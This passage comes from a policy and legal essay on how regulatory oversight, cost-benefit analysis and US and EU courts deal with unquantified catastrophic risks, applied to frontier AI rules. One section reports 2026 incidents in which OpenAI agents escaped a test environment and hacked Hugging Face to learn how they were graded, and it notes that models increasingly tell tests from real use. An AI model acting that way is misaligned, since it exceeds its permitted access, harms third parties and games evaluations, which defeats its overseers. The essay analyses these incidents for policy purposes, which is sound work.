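### Tiny probabilities of enormous losses

Cost-benefit analysis can compare measurable and speculative harms, but it can give absurd results when the possible loss is large enough. The judge and legal scholar Richard Posner put the cost of human extinction at a minimum of $600 trillion. At that figure, removing a one-in-a-million chance of extinction is worth $600 million, and removing even a one-in-a-billion chance is worth $600,000. Posner's example was a particle accelerator, which some scientists had suggested had a minute chance of creating a "strangelet", a clump of quarks that would collapse the Earth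 into a dense sphere. If a suggestion like that is enough to outweigh everything else, anyone can stop any project by imagining a way it could cause extinction.

Phillips-Robins shows that ignoring tiny probabilities also causes problems. A 99.999% chance of saving a million lives is clearly better than the certainty of saving one. Accepting a slightly lower chance of saving many more lives also looks sensible, and so does each further trade of this kind. After enough trades, the regulator has a near-zero chance of saving a vast number. Anyone who rejects that result has to say which trade was wrong.

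His solution is to trust extraordinary estimates less. Suppose an agency knows from experience that the effects of a certain kind of programme follow a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 100 lives. Suppose also that the likely error in any new estimate is as large as the estimate itself. The standard formula for combining that experience with a new estimate then shrinks a claim of 100 lives saved to 50, a claim of 1,000 to about 10 and a claim of a million to 0.01.

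But assuming a bell curve practically rules out enormous effects from the start. Phillips-Robins himself notes that pandemics follow a different pattern, in which the worst few cause most of the deaths. An agency that assumed that pattern would shrink large claims much less, so the solution works best for programmes whose effects are known to be modest.

He therefore wants agencies to start with numbers and then make a plausible case in words, especially when a few tiny probabilities drive the result. The strangelet worry fails the verbal test because cosmic rays have struck the Moon for billions of years without destroying it. This test is looser than requiring measured frequencies, and its outcome depends on who judges the explanation, since an inventive official can make many dangers sound plausible. But it does give critics an explanation to challenge, unlike a bare probability.

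The problem of tiny probabilities may also have little bearing on AI, because the tournament medians of 0.38% and 3% are not tiny by the standards of safety regulation. Narayanan and Kapoor say that even a 1% risk of a catastrophe that threatened billions of lives would justify drastic measures, but they object that nobody has good grounds for the 1% estimate.

### The SB 1047 veto and the supply of evidence

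The demand for evidence had a prominent success in September 2024, when Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have placed safety duties on developers of the most expensive AI models. He wrote in his veto message that California's approach "must be based on empirical evidence and science" (quoted in Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025, *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*). Members of Congress from California, including Zoe Lofgren, had written to him that there was little scientific evidence of advanced models causing mass casualties.

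The legitimacy argument does little to support this veto. It applies to unelected officials, but an elected legislature passed SB 1047, and legislatures may act on contested judgments. The bill banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it also required developers to write safety plans and report incidents. Weak evidence is a much better reason to reject the ban than to reject the reporting duties. A year later Newsom signed SB 53, a narrower law that mainly requires disclosure.

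Casper and colleagues base their reply on the distinction between substantive and process rules. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with AI, as a ban on an ingredient limits what food companies may sell. Process rules govern how developers do their work, as labeling rules require food companies to print nutrition information. They argue that scientific uncertainty can be a good reason to delay substantive rules, but that it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because process rules produce the missing evidence. They list 15 measures, including registration of frontier models, independent risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. By their count, in February 2025 the EU had fully adopted nine of the 15, while the US and the UK had each adopted one, a government AI safety institute.

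They also point out that much of the evidence regulators are waiting for comes from the companies that regulation would affect. After users found in 2023 that Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes threatened them, the company fixed the problems but never published a report on their causes. Lawyers commonly advise companies not to write down dangers they discover, because the documents could be used against them in court. If regulators may act only on existing evidence, a company can protect itself from regulation by not looking for dangers in its products.

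Casper and colleagues compare calls for more evidence with the tactics of the tobacco and fossil fuel industries, and criticise one prominent call because five of its seventeen authors had undisclosed ties to AI companies. Those ties are a reason to check the argument, but they don't refute it. The tobacco comparison is also weaker than it looks, because regulators of frontier models often have no measurements like those the tobacco companies denied. By 1965, when a doctor told Congress that the evidence did not yet justify action, researchers had already linked smoking to disease in large populations.

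The proposal for process rules is the strongest part of the reply. The rules would require little of developers, and several leading companies have already promised to do some of it. Casper and colleagues call the cost of registering a model practically negligible, though they give no figures. But process rules postpone part of the problem, because an agency that has collected safety plans and incident reports must still decide how much evidence would justify a restriction.

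Waiting may not make that decision easier. Bengio and colleagues aim to help governments with this "evidence dilemma," which they trace partly to speed, since the best AI systems improve from month to month while a major law can take years. Developers also know things that regulators do not, such as a model's training data and its results in internal tests. And models have become better at distinguishing tests from real use, so a dangerous ability could go undetected. The case for waiting depends on evidence improving with time, but under these conditions it could get worse.

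### How Narayanan and Kapoor have changed their views

By September 2026, AI developers had reported several incidents in which they lost control of their own systems. In the best known, hundreds of OpenAI agents gained access to the internet during a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how they were being graded. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) revised some of their views in response, in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*. They wrote that they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions and had underestimated how fast AI could improve at tasks such as hacking. They now think that AI agents might soon make large-scale cyberattacks possible and that this calls for urgent action, even though they "cannot yet be certain".

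In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* a research organisation whose work will include measuring progress towards AI that automates AI research. They call advanced AI transformative, but still expect it to improve faster than people and organisations adapt to it, and still want resilience to be the central defence.

The changes they list concern companies' conduct and the speed of progress, and do not alter their objection to extinction probabilities. But on cyberattacks, they now recommend acting on a documented danger and a plausible account of how it could grow, without assigning a probability. Phillips-Robins asks agencies for something similar, but with numbers.

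They also think the incidents support their view that AI dangers emerge gradually, because the agents' behaviour became public while the agents were still bad at covering their tracks and far from able to do serious harm. If small failures reliably come before large ones, agencies can wait for evidence with little risk. Casper and colleagues give a counterexample, the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine successful missions before the launch that destroyed it. Regulators have a good chance of seeing a warning with cyberattacks, which are frequent and mostly limited, but the first observed case of an engineered pandemic could be the catastrophe.

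## The case that politics and missing mandates matter more than oversight

Critics and defenders of oversight mostly agree that it shapes what agencies work on. Others think it changes little beyond the details of rules. In their view, agencies neglect catastrophic risks because no law makes these risks their responsibility, politicians gain little from addressing them, and people reason badly about rare events. Some add that agencies do too much about a speculative danger once it catches the public's attention.

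### Missing mandates, short horizons and poor intuition

Livermore complains that reviewers ignore what agencies leave undone, but this is not one of his three main explanations for the neglect of catastrophic risk. One of the three is legal, that statutes usually give each agency a subject and catastrophes cut across subjects. When Covid-19 reached the United States, cities, states and the federal government each held some of the relevant powers, and separate agencies handled outbreak monitoring, drug development and medical supplies. Earlier coronavirus outbreaks had given ample warning, but no agency had a clear duty to prepare for a severe pandemic. Livermore wrote in 2022 that authority over advanced AI was so unclear that it was difficult to name even a default agency.

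Accountability demands cannot push an agency away from work it has no legal power to do. The missing-mandate explanation is also easier to test than most, because a legislature can supply the mandate, as the EU did for general-purpose models, and researchers can then see whether the agency does the work or shifts to work that is easier to measure.

Livermore's political argument helps explain why the mandate is missing. National politicians depend on today's voters in one country, while most of the people a global catastrophe would harm live abroad or have not been born. If an asteroid strike has a one-in-a-million chance of happening each year, the chance over ten years is about one in 100,000, which a minister might reasonably ignore, but over 50,000 years it is about 5%. Climate policy shows the same problem across borders. The Obama and Biden administrations counted the worldwide damage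 from American emissions, whereas the first Trump administration preferred to count only the damage inside the United States.

The argument about time horizons fits AI less well than asteroids. Livermore assumes that most catastrophes are unlikely in the next few decades, but many people who worry about AI expect the danger within their own lifetimes, when today's voters would be among the victims. Some economists argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis favours preventing such catastrophes even if it counts only living citizens. If so, short horizons alone cannot explain why governments do so little.

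Livermore's remaining explanation is psychological. People sometimes ignore probabilities below a certain threshold. They also avoid thinking about horrors they feel helpless to prevent, and may play down a risk because they dislike the remedy, such as closer government supervision of technology. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) similarly argue that warnings of extinction from AI have failed to produce lasting public mobilisation, partly because people avoid thoughts of death and underestimate exponential growth, while concern rises when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. Yet Livermore concedes that people also overestimate dangers that are vivid or that they dread.

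Politics and missing mandates can also explain the neglect of risks that scientists can roughly quantify. Livermore's list includes asteroid impacts and climate change, and difficulty of measurement is a poor explanation for the neglect of either. That difficulty could still worsen the neglect of AI risk, which has the same political disadvantages and no record of past events to count.

Critics of oversight could also reply that electoral politics is a form of accountability, since voters judge legislators, who then question agencies. But this form of accountability calls for a different remedy, because an agency head who avoids a subject that legislators don't care about will not start work on it if auditors relax the performance indicators.

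### How rarely review stops a rule

OIRA's reviewers block few rules, though one might expect them to block many if oversight kept agencies away from uncounted risks. *OIRA Past and Future* (Dudley 2019), by a former head of the office, gives the commonly cited figure that agencies withdraw 6% of rules during OIRA's review, taken from the government's public database of reviews. It adds that OIRA formally returns fewer than 1% of rules to the agency and that more than 65% pass with changes. A change can be as small as an editorial correction that the agency made itself.

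The 6% figure is a poor measure of OIRA's power. Ballotpedia's *Completed OIRA review of federal administrative agency rules* explains that an agency may revise a withdrawn rule and submit it again, so some withdrawals are only delays. Others are effectively refusals, because OIRA publishes a letter of objection when it returns a rule, and Dudley reports from experience that agency heads often withdraw a rule to avoid this rebuke. The percentage also covers roughly 600 rules a year, many of which raise no concerns, and a costly rule on frontier models would be far from typical of them.

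Delay can also prevent a rule from being issued. The average review takes just under 60 days, but in 2013 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) withdrew guidance on the scope of the Clean Water Act after 575 days at OIRA (Goodwin 2013, *Transparency Withdrawn*). The executive order allows 90 days and one 30-day extension. Dudley says that very long reviews usually mean a policy conflict within the administration. She cites a report that traced a slowdown in 2012 partly to worries about issuing costly or controversial rules before that year's presidential election. In such cases, the rule stops at OIRA for political reasons.

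Hahn and Tetlock (2008), in *Has Economic Analysis Improved Regulatory Decisions?*, found little compelling evidence that the analysis has a large overall effect, though they could not rule one out. One study they discuss, by Scott Farrow, covered 69 rules proposed between 1967 and 1991. If reviewers had based their decisions on cost-effectiveness, the rejected rules should have cost much more per life saved than the accepted ones, but they cost only slightly more. Hahn and Tetlock also looked at 95 major rules from 1995 to 2005 for which agencies had estimated substantial costs and benefits in money terms. The government adopted 14 rules that would probably fail a cost-benefit test on the agencies' own figures.

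The government has also adopted rules when important numbers were missing. In a sample of 74 analyses of environmental rules, 69% gave no figure for net benefits. In 2003 and 2004, the government adopted rules costing more than $3 billion without a monetary estimate of their benefits. Hahn and Tetlock cite homeland security rules as one example. These are the closest parallel to AI catastrophe, because the frequency of future terrorist attacks is also very hard to estimate. However, those rules were a response to the September 11 attacks, and frontier models have had no comparable disaster.

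One of Hahn and Tetlock's examples supports the critics of oversight more than it first appears to. The Reagan administration took office planning to drop a rule that reduced lead in petrol. Analysts then estimated that the benefits, mostly from lower blood pressure in adults, far exceeded the costs, and the government adopted a stricter rule instead. Analysis can evidently strengthen a rule as well as weaken it, but it did so here because doctors could measure lead in blood and economists could price the illnesses. Analysts could not make the same kind of case for a rule against loss of control over AI.

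The larger gap in the evidence is that these figures cover only rules that agencies chose to propose. Hahn and Tetlock think the main effect of analysis may be to deter officials from proposing unsound rules at all, which most statistics don't capture. They welcome this deterrence and critics of oversight fear it, but counting withdrawals doesn't measure it.

On this record, a weak cost-benefit analysis would seldom stop a frontier AI rule that the president wanted, and a president who opposed the rule would not need the analysis to stop it. But the evidence predates June 2024, when the Supreme Court ended *Chevron* deference, under which judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, so courts may now treat such a rule differently. The change mainly affects whether an agency has the power to act, and only indirectly whether its evidence is good enough. This makes a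 clear mandate more valuable, which strengthens Livermore's legal explanation.

### When agencies do too much about speculative dangers

Stephen Breyer, a federal judge who later joined the Supreme Court, argued in *Breaking the Vicious Circle* (1993) that US agencies often spend too much on small risks. He described a circle in which public alarm prompts Congress to write strict laws, regulators fill gaps in the science with cautious assumptions, and the results feed more alarm. Agencies then pay heavily to remove the last traces of one hazard while larger hazards get little attention. Breyer wanted a small group of experienced civil servants, protected from political pressure, to set priorities across agencies.

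Figures collected by Hahn and Tetlock fit this complaint. Rules against substances linked to cancer generally cost more per life saved than rules against accidents. A 1993 rule requiring childproof lighters cost about $100,000 per life saved, while a 1991 rule on solid waste cost over $100 billion. Deaths caused by lighters are easy to count, but regulators usually have to use models to estimate how many cancers low-level exposure causes. If agencies preferred countable harms, they would be unlikely to spend so much on harms they have to estimate.

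Kuran and Sunstein (1999), in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, explain how such alarms grow. People judge how likely something is partly by how easily they can recall an example, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. After a striking event, some people express fear. Others who know little about the subject take that fear as evidence of danger, and still others keep their doubts to themselves to avoid looking callous. Each new expression of fear makes examples easier to recall, so belief in the danger spreads further. Kuran and Sunstein call this an availability cascade and call activists who try to start one availability entrepreneurs.

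Kuran and Sunstein's main example is Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State built around a site where a company had buried more than 21,000 tons of chemical waste. In 1978 residents began to blame the waste for their illnesses. The EPA had found contamination but did not consider it threatening, and the local health department pointed to studies that had found no leukaemia. These findings did not reassure residents. The state governor, who was campaigning for re-election, agreed to move 239 families. In 1980, a day after residents held two EPA officials hostage, President Carter ordered that 700 more families be moved. Congress passed the Superfund law that year, setting aside $1.6 billion to clean up waste sites, and by 1994 it had allocated $13.6 billion. Kuran and Sunstein report that later studies found no abnormal health trends among the residents.

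In this case, the elected politicians who oversee agencies pushed them towards a danger supported by little evidence. Kuran and Sunstein propose safeguards including peer review, cost-benefit analysis and better protection for civil servants against public pressure. These include some of the same demands for evidence that critics blame for neglect. Kuran and Sunstein also accept that campaigns can usefully draw attention to real problems the public has ignored.

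The theory is better at explaining alarms afterwards than at predicting them. Kuran and Sunstein say that the same facts can lead to panic or to calm, depending on the first reports, and that when those reports are reassuring, anyone who raises the alarm looks foolish. A cascade also usually needs a striking event to start it. An agency might therefore ignore the risk of AI catastrophe for years and then overreact after a frightening incident, so evidence of overreaction in one period does not disprove neglect in another.

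Scholars also disagree about whether popular fears are errors. *Fear of Democracy* (Kahan, Slovic and colleagues, 2006) replies to Sunstein that disputes about risk reflect conflicting cultural worldviews, which expert cost-benefit analysis hides. It favors democratic procedures that make regulation rational while respecting those worldviews. This objection applies more strongly to which risks people should accept than to whether the water at Love Canal was making anyone ill.

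### Whether talk of catastrophe crowds out present harms

Some critics think AI catastrophe has already had its cascade of public attention. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The White House and Downing Street had already discussed extinction risk by then. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the UK House of Lords has said that such fears are exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems, though it did not rule out catastrophe. So a legislature, one of the bodies that agencies answer to, was openly asking for the tilt toward measurable harms.

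*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested the distraction claim on the public. In three online experiments in 2024, 10,800 people in the US and the UK were assigned to read five headlines about one topic (AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits) or to read none. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of outcome. In the second and third experiments, they also rated how likely the outcomes were and how much they would matter.

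Headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. The only sign that they distracted people from these harms came from the second experiment, where the rated impact of immediate harms fell by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. This drop was just short of statistical significance after correcting for multiple hypotheses, and the larger third experiment did not find one.

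This is good evidence against the idea that people have a fixed stock of worry. It is weaker evidence about government, because a participant can rate both kinds of harm highly, whereas an agency has to divide a limited staff between them. Five headlines are also little exposure compared with years of news coverage. Determining whether regulators have neglected present harms requires examining their record.

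The experiments are also relevant to Livermore's political argument. In the third experiment, participants in every group considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones, even after reading about extinction. A politician who followed voters with these views would prioritize bias, misinformation and job losses without prompting from an auditor or a judge.

### Where the views part

The disagreement about oversight is partly a factual one about whether judges accept a reasoned explanation when numbers are unavailable. If they usually do, officials have less reason to fear lawsuits than critics of oversight suppose, although they may still fear them.

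The views also differ on whether cost-benefit analysis is an obstacle to rules against catastrophe. Reviewers may in practice treat an unquantified benefit as worth nothing, which would make almost any such rule look wasteful. But the losses from a catastrophe could be so large that even a cautious estimate favours action.

The hardest question to settle is whether agencies change their work in response to oversight. If they do not, judges and economists affect only the rules that reach them, and people who want more work on catastrophic AI risk should ask legislators for a mandate. If they do, the low withdrawal rate could result from oversight, because agencies would never send OIRA the rules most likely to fail.

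## Do courts strike down rules that rest on unquantified risks?

US courts have struck down some rules because the agency's figures were weak, but they have upheld others even when the agency admitted it had no figures. The outcome has depended mostly on how Congress worded the statute and whether the agency used the evidence it had. The best-known cases concern cars, chemicals, nuclear power and the climate. Lawyers remember them because they were close or surprising, so they are a better guide to the reasoning judges accept than to how often agencies win.

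### How a court examines an agency's reasons

The standard account of arbitrary-and-capricious review comes from a dispute about seat belts. In 1977 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets safety standards for US cars, ordered carmakers to install either airbags or seat belts that fasten automatically. It estimated that these would prevent about 12,000 deaths a year. In 1981, under a new president, NHTSA repealed the order before it took effect, and insurers sued. By the time of the repeal, carmakers planned to put automatic belts in about 99% of new cars, and owners would be able to permanently detach most of them. NHTSA said it could not reliably predict even a five-percentage-point rise in belt use, so it considered the cost of about $1 billion unreasonable.

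Justice White (1983), in *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of U.S., Inc. v. State Farm*, listed four faults that normally make a rule arbitrary:

- The agency relied on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider.
- It ignored an important aspect of the problem.
- Its explanation contradicts the evidence in front of it.
- Its conclusion is too implausible to put down to expertise or a difference of opinion.

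Judges may not replace the agency's judgment with their own. They also consider only the reasons the agency gave when it made the decision, so they may not uphold a poorly explained decision based on reasons its lawyers offer later.

All nine justices found fault with how NHTSA had treated airbags. The agency could have addressed the problem of detachable belts by requiring airbags instead, but it had not written one sentence about that option. On belts, the justices split five to four. The government argued that "substantial uncertainty" about a rule's benefits was enough to justify repealing it. White replied that the available data often don't settle a question, and that an agency may then act on its judgment, even without direct evidence for its conclusion. But it must discuss the evidence it has and connect it to its choice. In surveys, drivers with automatic belts had used them more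 than twice as often as drivers with manual ones. NHTSA could doubt that the difference would hold for all cars, but it had overlooked the role of habit, since an automatic belt keeps working until someone detaches it.

This test requires an agency to explain its decision, which it can do even for a harm with no record. The agency that lost in this case had used uncertainty as a reason to regulate less. But many statutes set stricter tests, and agencies' most famous losses over weak numbers came under two of those statutes.

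### Benzene and asbestos

Benzene, an ingredient of petrol and many solvents, causes leukaemia at high exposures. In 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) lowered the limit in workplace air from 10 parts per million (ppm) to 1 ppm. It had very little evidence about exposures below 10 ppm, and the best was a Dow Chemical study that found three leukaemia deaths among 594 workers, where 0.2 would have been normal. The researchers thought other chemicals might be responsible. OSHA relied instead on its general policy for carcinogens, which was to assume that no exposure was safe unless industry proved otherwise, and to set the lowest limit that industry could feasibly meet. OSHA estimated that the rule would require about $266 million in capital spending and reduce exposure for 35,000 workers.

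The Supreme Court overturned OSHA's benzene limit in *Industrial Union Dept., AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute*. Justice Stevens (1980) wrote for four of the nine justices that the statute allowed OSHA to regulate only a "significant risk". In a part of the opinion that only two other justices joined, he wrote that OSHA had to show that such a risk more likely than not existed, but that this requirement was "not a mathematical straitjacket" and OSHA did not have to calculate an exact probability. He wrote that a one-in-a-billion chance of dying from a drink of chlorinated water was clearly not significant, but that a reasonable person might well act on a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying from regularly breathing petrol vapour. OSHA could also use assumptions that err towards safety, as long as a body of reputable scientists supported them.

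OSHA might have met this test in 1978. An industry witness had calculated that the lower limit would prevent at most two deaths every six years among about 30,000 workers. Over a 45-year career, that comes to 15 deaths, or one worker in 2,000, which is far closer to Stevens's example of a significant risk than to his example of an insignificant one. OSHA called the estimate too low but offered none of its own, saying that precise figures were impossible. It lost because it had not made a finding of significant risk, and Stevens expressed no opinion on whether the evidence could have supported one.

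Better numbers came from *Benzene and leukemia* (1987), which compared deaths among exposed workers with the number normally expected. Workers with the lowest cumulative exposure died of leukaemia 1.09 times as often as expected, and those with the highest exposure 66 times as often. In September of that year, OSHA's *Benzene* (1987) set the limit at 1 ppm again, and this time the limit survived. According to The Synergist's *More lessons from early warnings* (2016), OSHA predicted that ten workers in 1,000 would die even at 1 ppm, and it went no lower only because industry could not feasibly meet a lower limit.

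The delay probably caused deaths. *Quantitative assessment of lives lost due to delay in the regulation* estimates that exposures above 1 ppm between 1978 and 1987 will eventually cause between 30 and 490 extra leukaemia deaths. The range is very wide, and OSHA itself took seven years to respond to the ruling, but this is some evidence that demanding measurement can do harm. In 1985, the significant-risk test also led OSHA to decide against lower exposure limits for dust in cottonseed oil mills. According to a Department of Justice brief, OSHA found too little evidence of a significant risk, although medical experts agreed that the dust was biologically active and recommended monitoring workers' health, partly to find out how large the risk was.

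Asbestos, by contrast, was known to kill people. The EPA spent ten years preparing a ban on almost all asbestos products and issued it in 1989 under the Toxic Substances Control Act. It estimated that the ban would save 202 lives, or 148 if it discounted future benefits, and would cost $450 million to $800 million. That is $2.2 million to $5.4 million per life.

The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, threw out most of the ban. In *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA*, Judge Smith (1991) applied a "substantial evidence" test that courts generally consider stricter than arbitrary-and-capricious review. The statute required the EPA to choose the least burdensome rule that would provide adequate protection, but the agency had compared its ban only with doing nothing, not with milder measures such as warning labels. For some products, it had borrowed exposure figures from similar products and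 disclosed this only after the public hearings had ended. It had also counted lives saved only up to the year 2000 and treated all later ones as an unquantified benefit. In a passage quoted in *Unreasonable Risk* (Rothschild, 2023), Smith accepted that unquantified benefits can "permissibly tip the balance in close cases", but not that they can justify unlimited costs.

Many EPA staff and environmental groups concluded that no ban could survive cost-benefit analysis. Rothschild, who studied the EPA's internal documents, disagrees. She argues that the agency already had the information to quantify many more of the benefits and could have justified the ban by doing so. She also blames a long dispute with the White House budget office over whether asbestos was a job for the EPA or for OSHA. For 25 years after the defeat, the EPA did not try again to use that section of the statute to ban a chemical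 already on the market. In 2016 Congress barred the EPA from considering costs when it decides whether a chemical poses an unreasonable risk, though the agency still considers them when it chooses what to do about the risk. In 2024 the EPA banned chrysotile, the only kind of asbestos still imported, and industry groups challenged that ban, also in the Fifth Circuit.

In both the benzene and asbestos cases, the agency that lost could have produced better figures than it did. Neither decision settles what a court would do if an agency had looked hard for figures and found none. Courts later rejected some agency decisions because of how they treated costs, as in *Michigan v. EPA* (2015) on power plants and *Business Roundtable* (2011) and *MetLife* (2016) on finance.

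### Rules that survived without a number

In 1973 the EPA ordered refiners to reduce the lead in petrol in stages. The Clean Air Act allowed it to control fuel additives that "will endanger" public health. People also absorb lead from food, water and paint, so the EPA could not point to anyone whom petrol alone had poisoned. It relied on measurements of lead in people's blood, comparisons between groups exposed to different amounts of airborne lead, and a hypothesis that children swallow lead dust that has settled on the ground. A three-judge panel of the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, rejected the rule by two to one. The full court then upheld it by five to four in *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* (1976).

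Judge J. Skelly Wright reasoned that endangering people means threatening them with harm, so an agency charged with preventing danger does not have to wait for the harm to occur. Because danger depends on both probability and severity, a smaller chance of a greater harm can be enough. When Congress has written a precautionary statute and the evidence is uncertain, Wright said, judges should not demand "rigorous step-by-step proof of cause and effect". In 1977 Congress put similar reasoning into the Clean Air Act, which now covers pollution that "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger" health or welfare. Later research on lead supported the EPA's position.

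The Supreme Court took a similar view of uncertainty in *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. NRDC* (1983), eighteen days before the seat belt decision. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had told its licensing boards for power plants to assume that permanently buried waste would not leak. No permanent repository existed, and the Commission admitted that the assumption was uncertain, but the Court upheld it unanimously. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor wrote that a court must generally be "at its most deferential" when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science. It helped that the Commission had discussed the uncertainty openly and had made pessimistic assumptions elsewhere, such as that all the volatile radioactive material would escape before the repository was sealed.

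The agency in this case had set an unmeasured risk at zero so that licensing could continue, though people often cite the decision as a victory for agencies that regulate under uncertainty. Courts applying the same deference would uphold an AI regulator's decision that the risk of losing control of a frontier model was too small to matter, provided the regulator explained it decently.

The closest precedent for a global risk is *Coalition for Responsible Regulation v. EPA* (2012). In 2009 the EPA had issued its endangerment finding, a formal judgment that greenhouse gases threaten public health and welfare. Companies and several states objected that the EPA had not said what concentration of gases was dangerous or how much harm would result. The D.C. Circuit held that the Clean Air Act did not require a numerical threshold, citing the statute's precautionary purpose and the complexity of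 climate science. But the court also said that the EPA had an "ocean of evidence", including major assessments by international and US scientific bodies. The evidence on loss of control over AI is far thinner, and experts disagree about it far more.

### Agencies that left out a risk they could not count

Courts have sometimes criticised agencies for ignoring an unmeasured risk. In *Center for Biological Diversity v. NHTSA* (2008), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, reviewed fuel economy standards for light trucks. NHTSA had put a dollar value on effects such as traffic noise, congestion and crashes, but none on lower carbon emissions, because published estimates of their value varied so widely. The court said the right value was uncertain but "certainly not zero", and sent the standards back to the agency. NHTSA had a range of published values to use, whereas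 nobody has comparable values for most AI catastrophes. Even so, an agency that put a dollar value on every cost of an AI rule but counted its main benefit as zero would be making much the same mistake.

*San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace v. NRC* (2006) is a closer parallel to AI misuse. A power company wanted to store spent nuclear fuel at its Diablo Canyon plant in California. Under the National Environmental Policy Act, agencies must study the environmental effects of major projects before approving them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused to study the effects of a terrorist attack on the site, partly because nobody could calculate the probability of one. The Ninth Circuit called precise quantification "beside the point" because the Commission was spending heavily to defend nuclear plants against terrorism, and so plainly did not consider the risk insignificant.

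This victory changed little. The Commission studied the possibility of an attack, concluded that one would have no significant environmental effect, and let the project continue. The Ninth Circuit accepted that result in 2011. By then, in a case about a New Jersey reactor, another appeals court had rejected the Ninth Circuit's earlier reasoning. The environmental statute requires agencies to study effects but not to prevent them.

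For a few years, federal regulations had gone further. Under 1978 rules from the Council on Environmental Quality, a White House office, an agency that lacked essential information about a project and could not get it at a reasonable cost had to describe the worst case and say how likely it was before going ahead. Courts enforced this requirement in 1983, when the Fifth Circuit required the Army Corps of Engineers to consider a supertanker losing its whole cargo of oil in Galveston Bay, and the Ninth Circuit required another agency to consider whether the herbicides it sprayed on Oregon forests might cause cancer.

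Agencies objected that someone could always imagine a worse case. In 1986 the council replaced the requirement with a narrower one, under which agencies had to discuss unlikely catastrophic effects only if the analysis was supported by credible scientific evidence and did not rest on "pure conjecture". Three years later, in a case about a ski resort, the Supreme Court confirmed that the environmental statute itself had never required a worst-case analysis. The council withdrew the 1986 rule and all its other regulations in 2025, and agencies now follow their own procedures. That year the Supreme Court also told judges, in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, to defer substantially to agencies' environmental studies. A court today would therefore be less likely to make an agency study an unquantified risk.

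### Why it is hard to sue an agency for doing nothing

Supreme Court doctrine firmly supports Livermore's complaint that reviewers rarely ask about missing rules. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), prisoners facing execution by lethal injection asked the Food and Drug Administration to stop states from using drugs it had not approved for that purpose, and the agency refused. The Court held that judges presumptively cannot review a decision not to enforce the law, because an agency must allocate limited staff and money and understands its own priorities better than a court does. It left room for exceptions, such as a statute that specifies when the agency must act, or a policy so extreme that it amounts to abandoning the agency's duties.

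In *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004), environmental groups argued that a federal agency had failed to protect possible wilderness areas in Utah from off-road vehicles, although a statute required it to keep such land fit for preservation. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously that judges can compel an agency to take only a discrete action that the law requires, and that a general duty to look after the land was too broad to enforce this way. Outsiders probably could not enforce a statute that required an agency to "promote the safe development of AI" either, but they could sue if the agency missed a deadline for issuing a specific rule.

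Anyone who sues must also have standing. According to the Congressional Research Service's *An Introduction to Judicial Review of Federal Agency Action* (2025), this means showing a concrete and particular injury that is actual or imminent, that the defendant caused and that a court could remedy. An applicant whom a hiring tool rejected because of her sex has such an injury, and a developer that objects to a new AI rule can point to the cost of complying with it. A person who fears that a frontier model will cause a catastrophe shares a speculative danger with everyone else, so a judge would probably dismiss the case before considering how serious the danger was. The standing requirement therefore directly favours measurable harms, because it helps decide whose complaints a court will hear.

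*Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007) is the main exception. In 1999 a group of organisations petitioned the EPA to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars. The EPA refused in 2003, saying that it lacked the power to do so and that regulating would be unwise anyway, partly because the science was uncertain. The Supreme Court ruled against the EPA by five to four. It found that Massachusetts had standing because it was losing coastline to rising seas, and gave some weight to its being a state. It also held that judges may review an agency's refusal to write a rule, although very deferentially. The EPA could decline to act if the science was too uncertain for a reasoned judgment, but it had to say so. It could not just mention some remaining uncertainty and cite unrelated policy reasons. The ruling led to the EPA's endangerment finding of 2009.

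Lawsuits can force an agency to regulate only in narrow circumstances. In Massachusetts v. EPA, the Clean Air Act required the EPA to regulate car emissions once it judged them dangerous, and the petitioners included a state that was already losing land to rising seas. People worried about AI would need a statute with a similar trigger and a plaintiff who is already being harmed.

### "Purely hypothetical" risk in European law

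The European Union has written the precautionary principle into its treaties, but its courts still require evidence. In 1998 the EU banned several antibiotics that farmers added to animal feed to speed up growth, fearing that bacteria in the animals would become resistant and pass that resistance to bacteria that infect people. One was virginiamycin, made by Pfizer. The EU's scientific committee on animal nutrition had concluded that the evidence did not justify a ban.

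In *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002), the EU's Court of First Instance upheld the ban. It held that a preventive measure cannot rest on "a purely hypothetical approach to the risk", meaning scientifically unverified conjecture. But the institutions could act before science had fully proved the risk or its size, provided the data available at the time adequately supported the concern. They could also depart from their scientific advisers if they gave reasons of comparable scientific quality.

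This leaves more room for precaution than Stevens's benzene opinion, because the EU did not have to show that the harm was more likely than not to be significant. But the antibiotic risk was better documented than the risk of most AI catastrophes. Scientists already knew that bacteria could pass resistance to each other, though not how often this happened between farm animals and people. A ban on models that help people make biological weapons could rest on similar evidence about individual steps toward the harm. A ban based only on a thought experiment about a superintelligent system could be struck down because the risk is "purely hypothetical".

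### What has changed since *Loper Bright*

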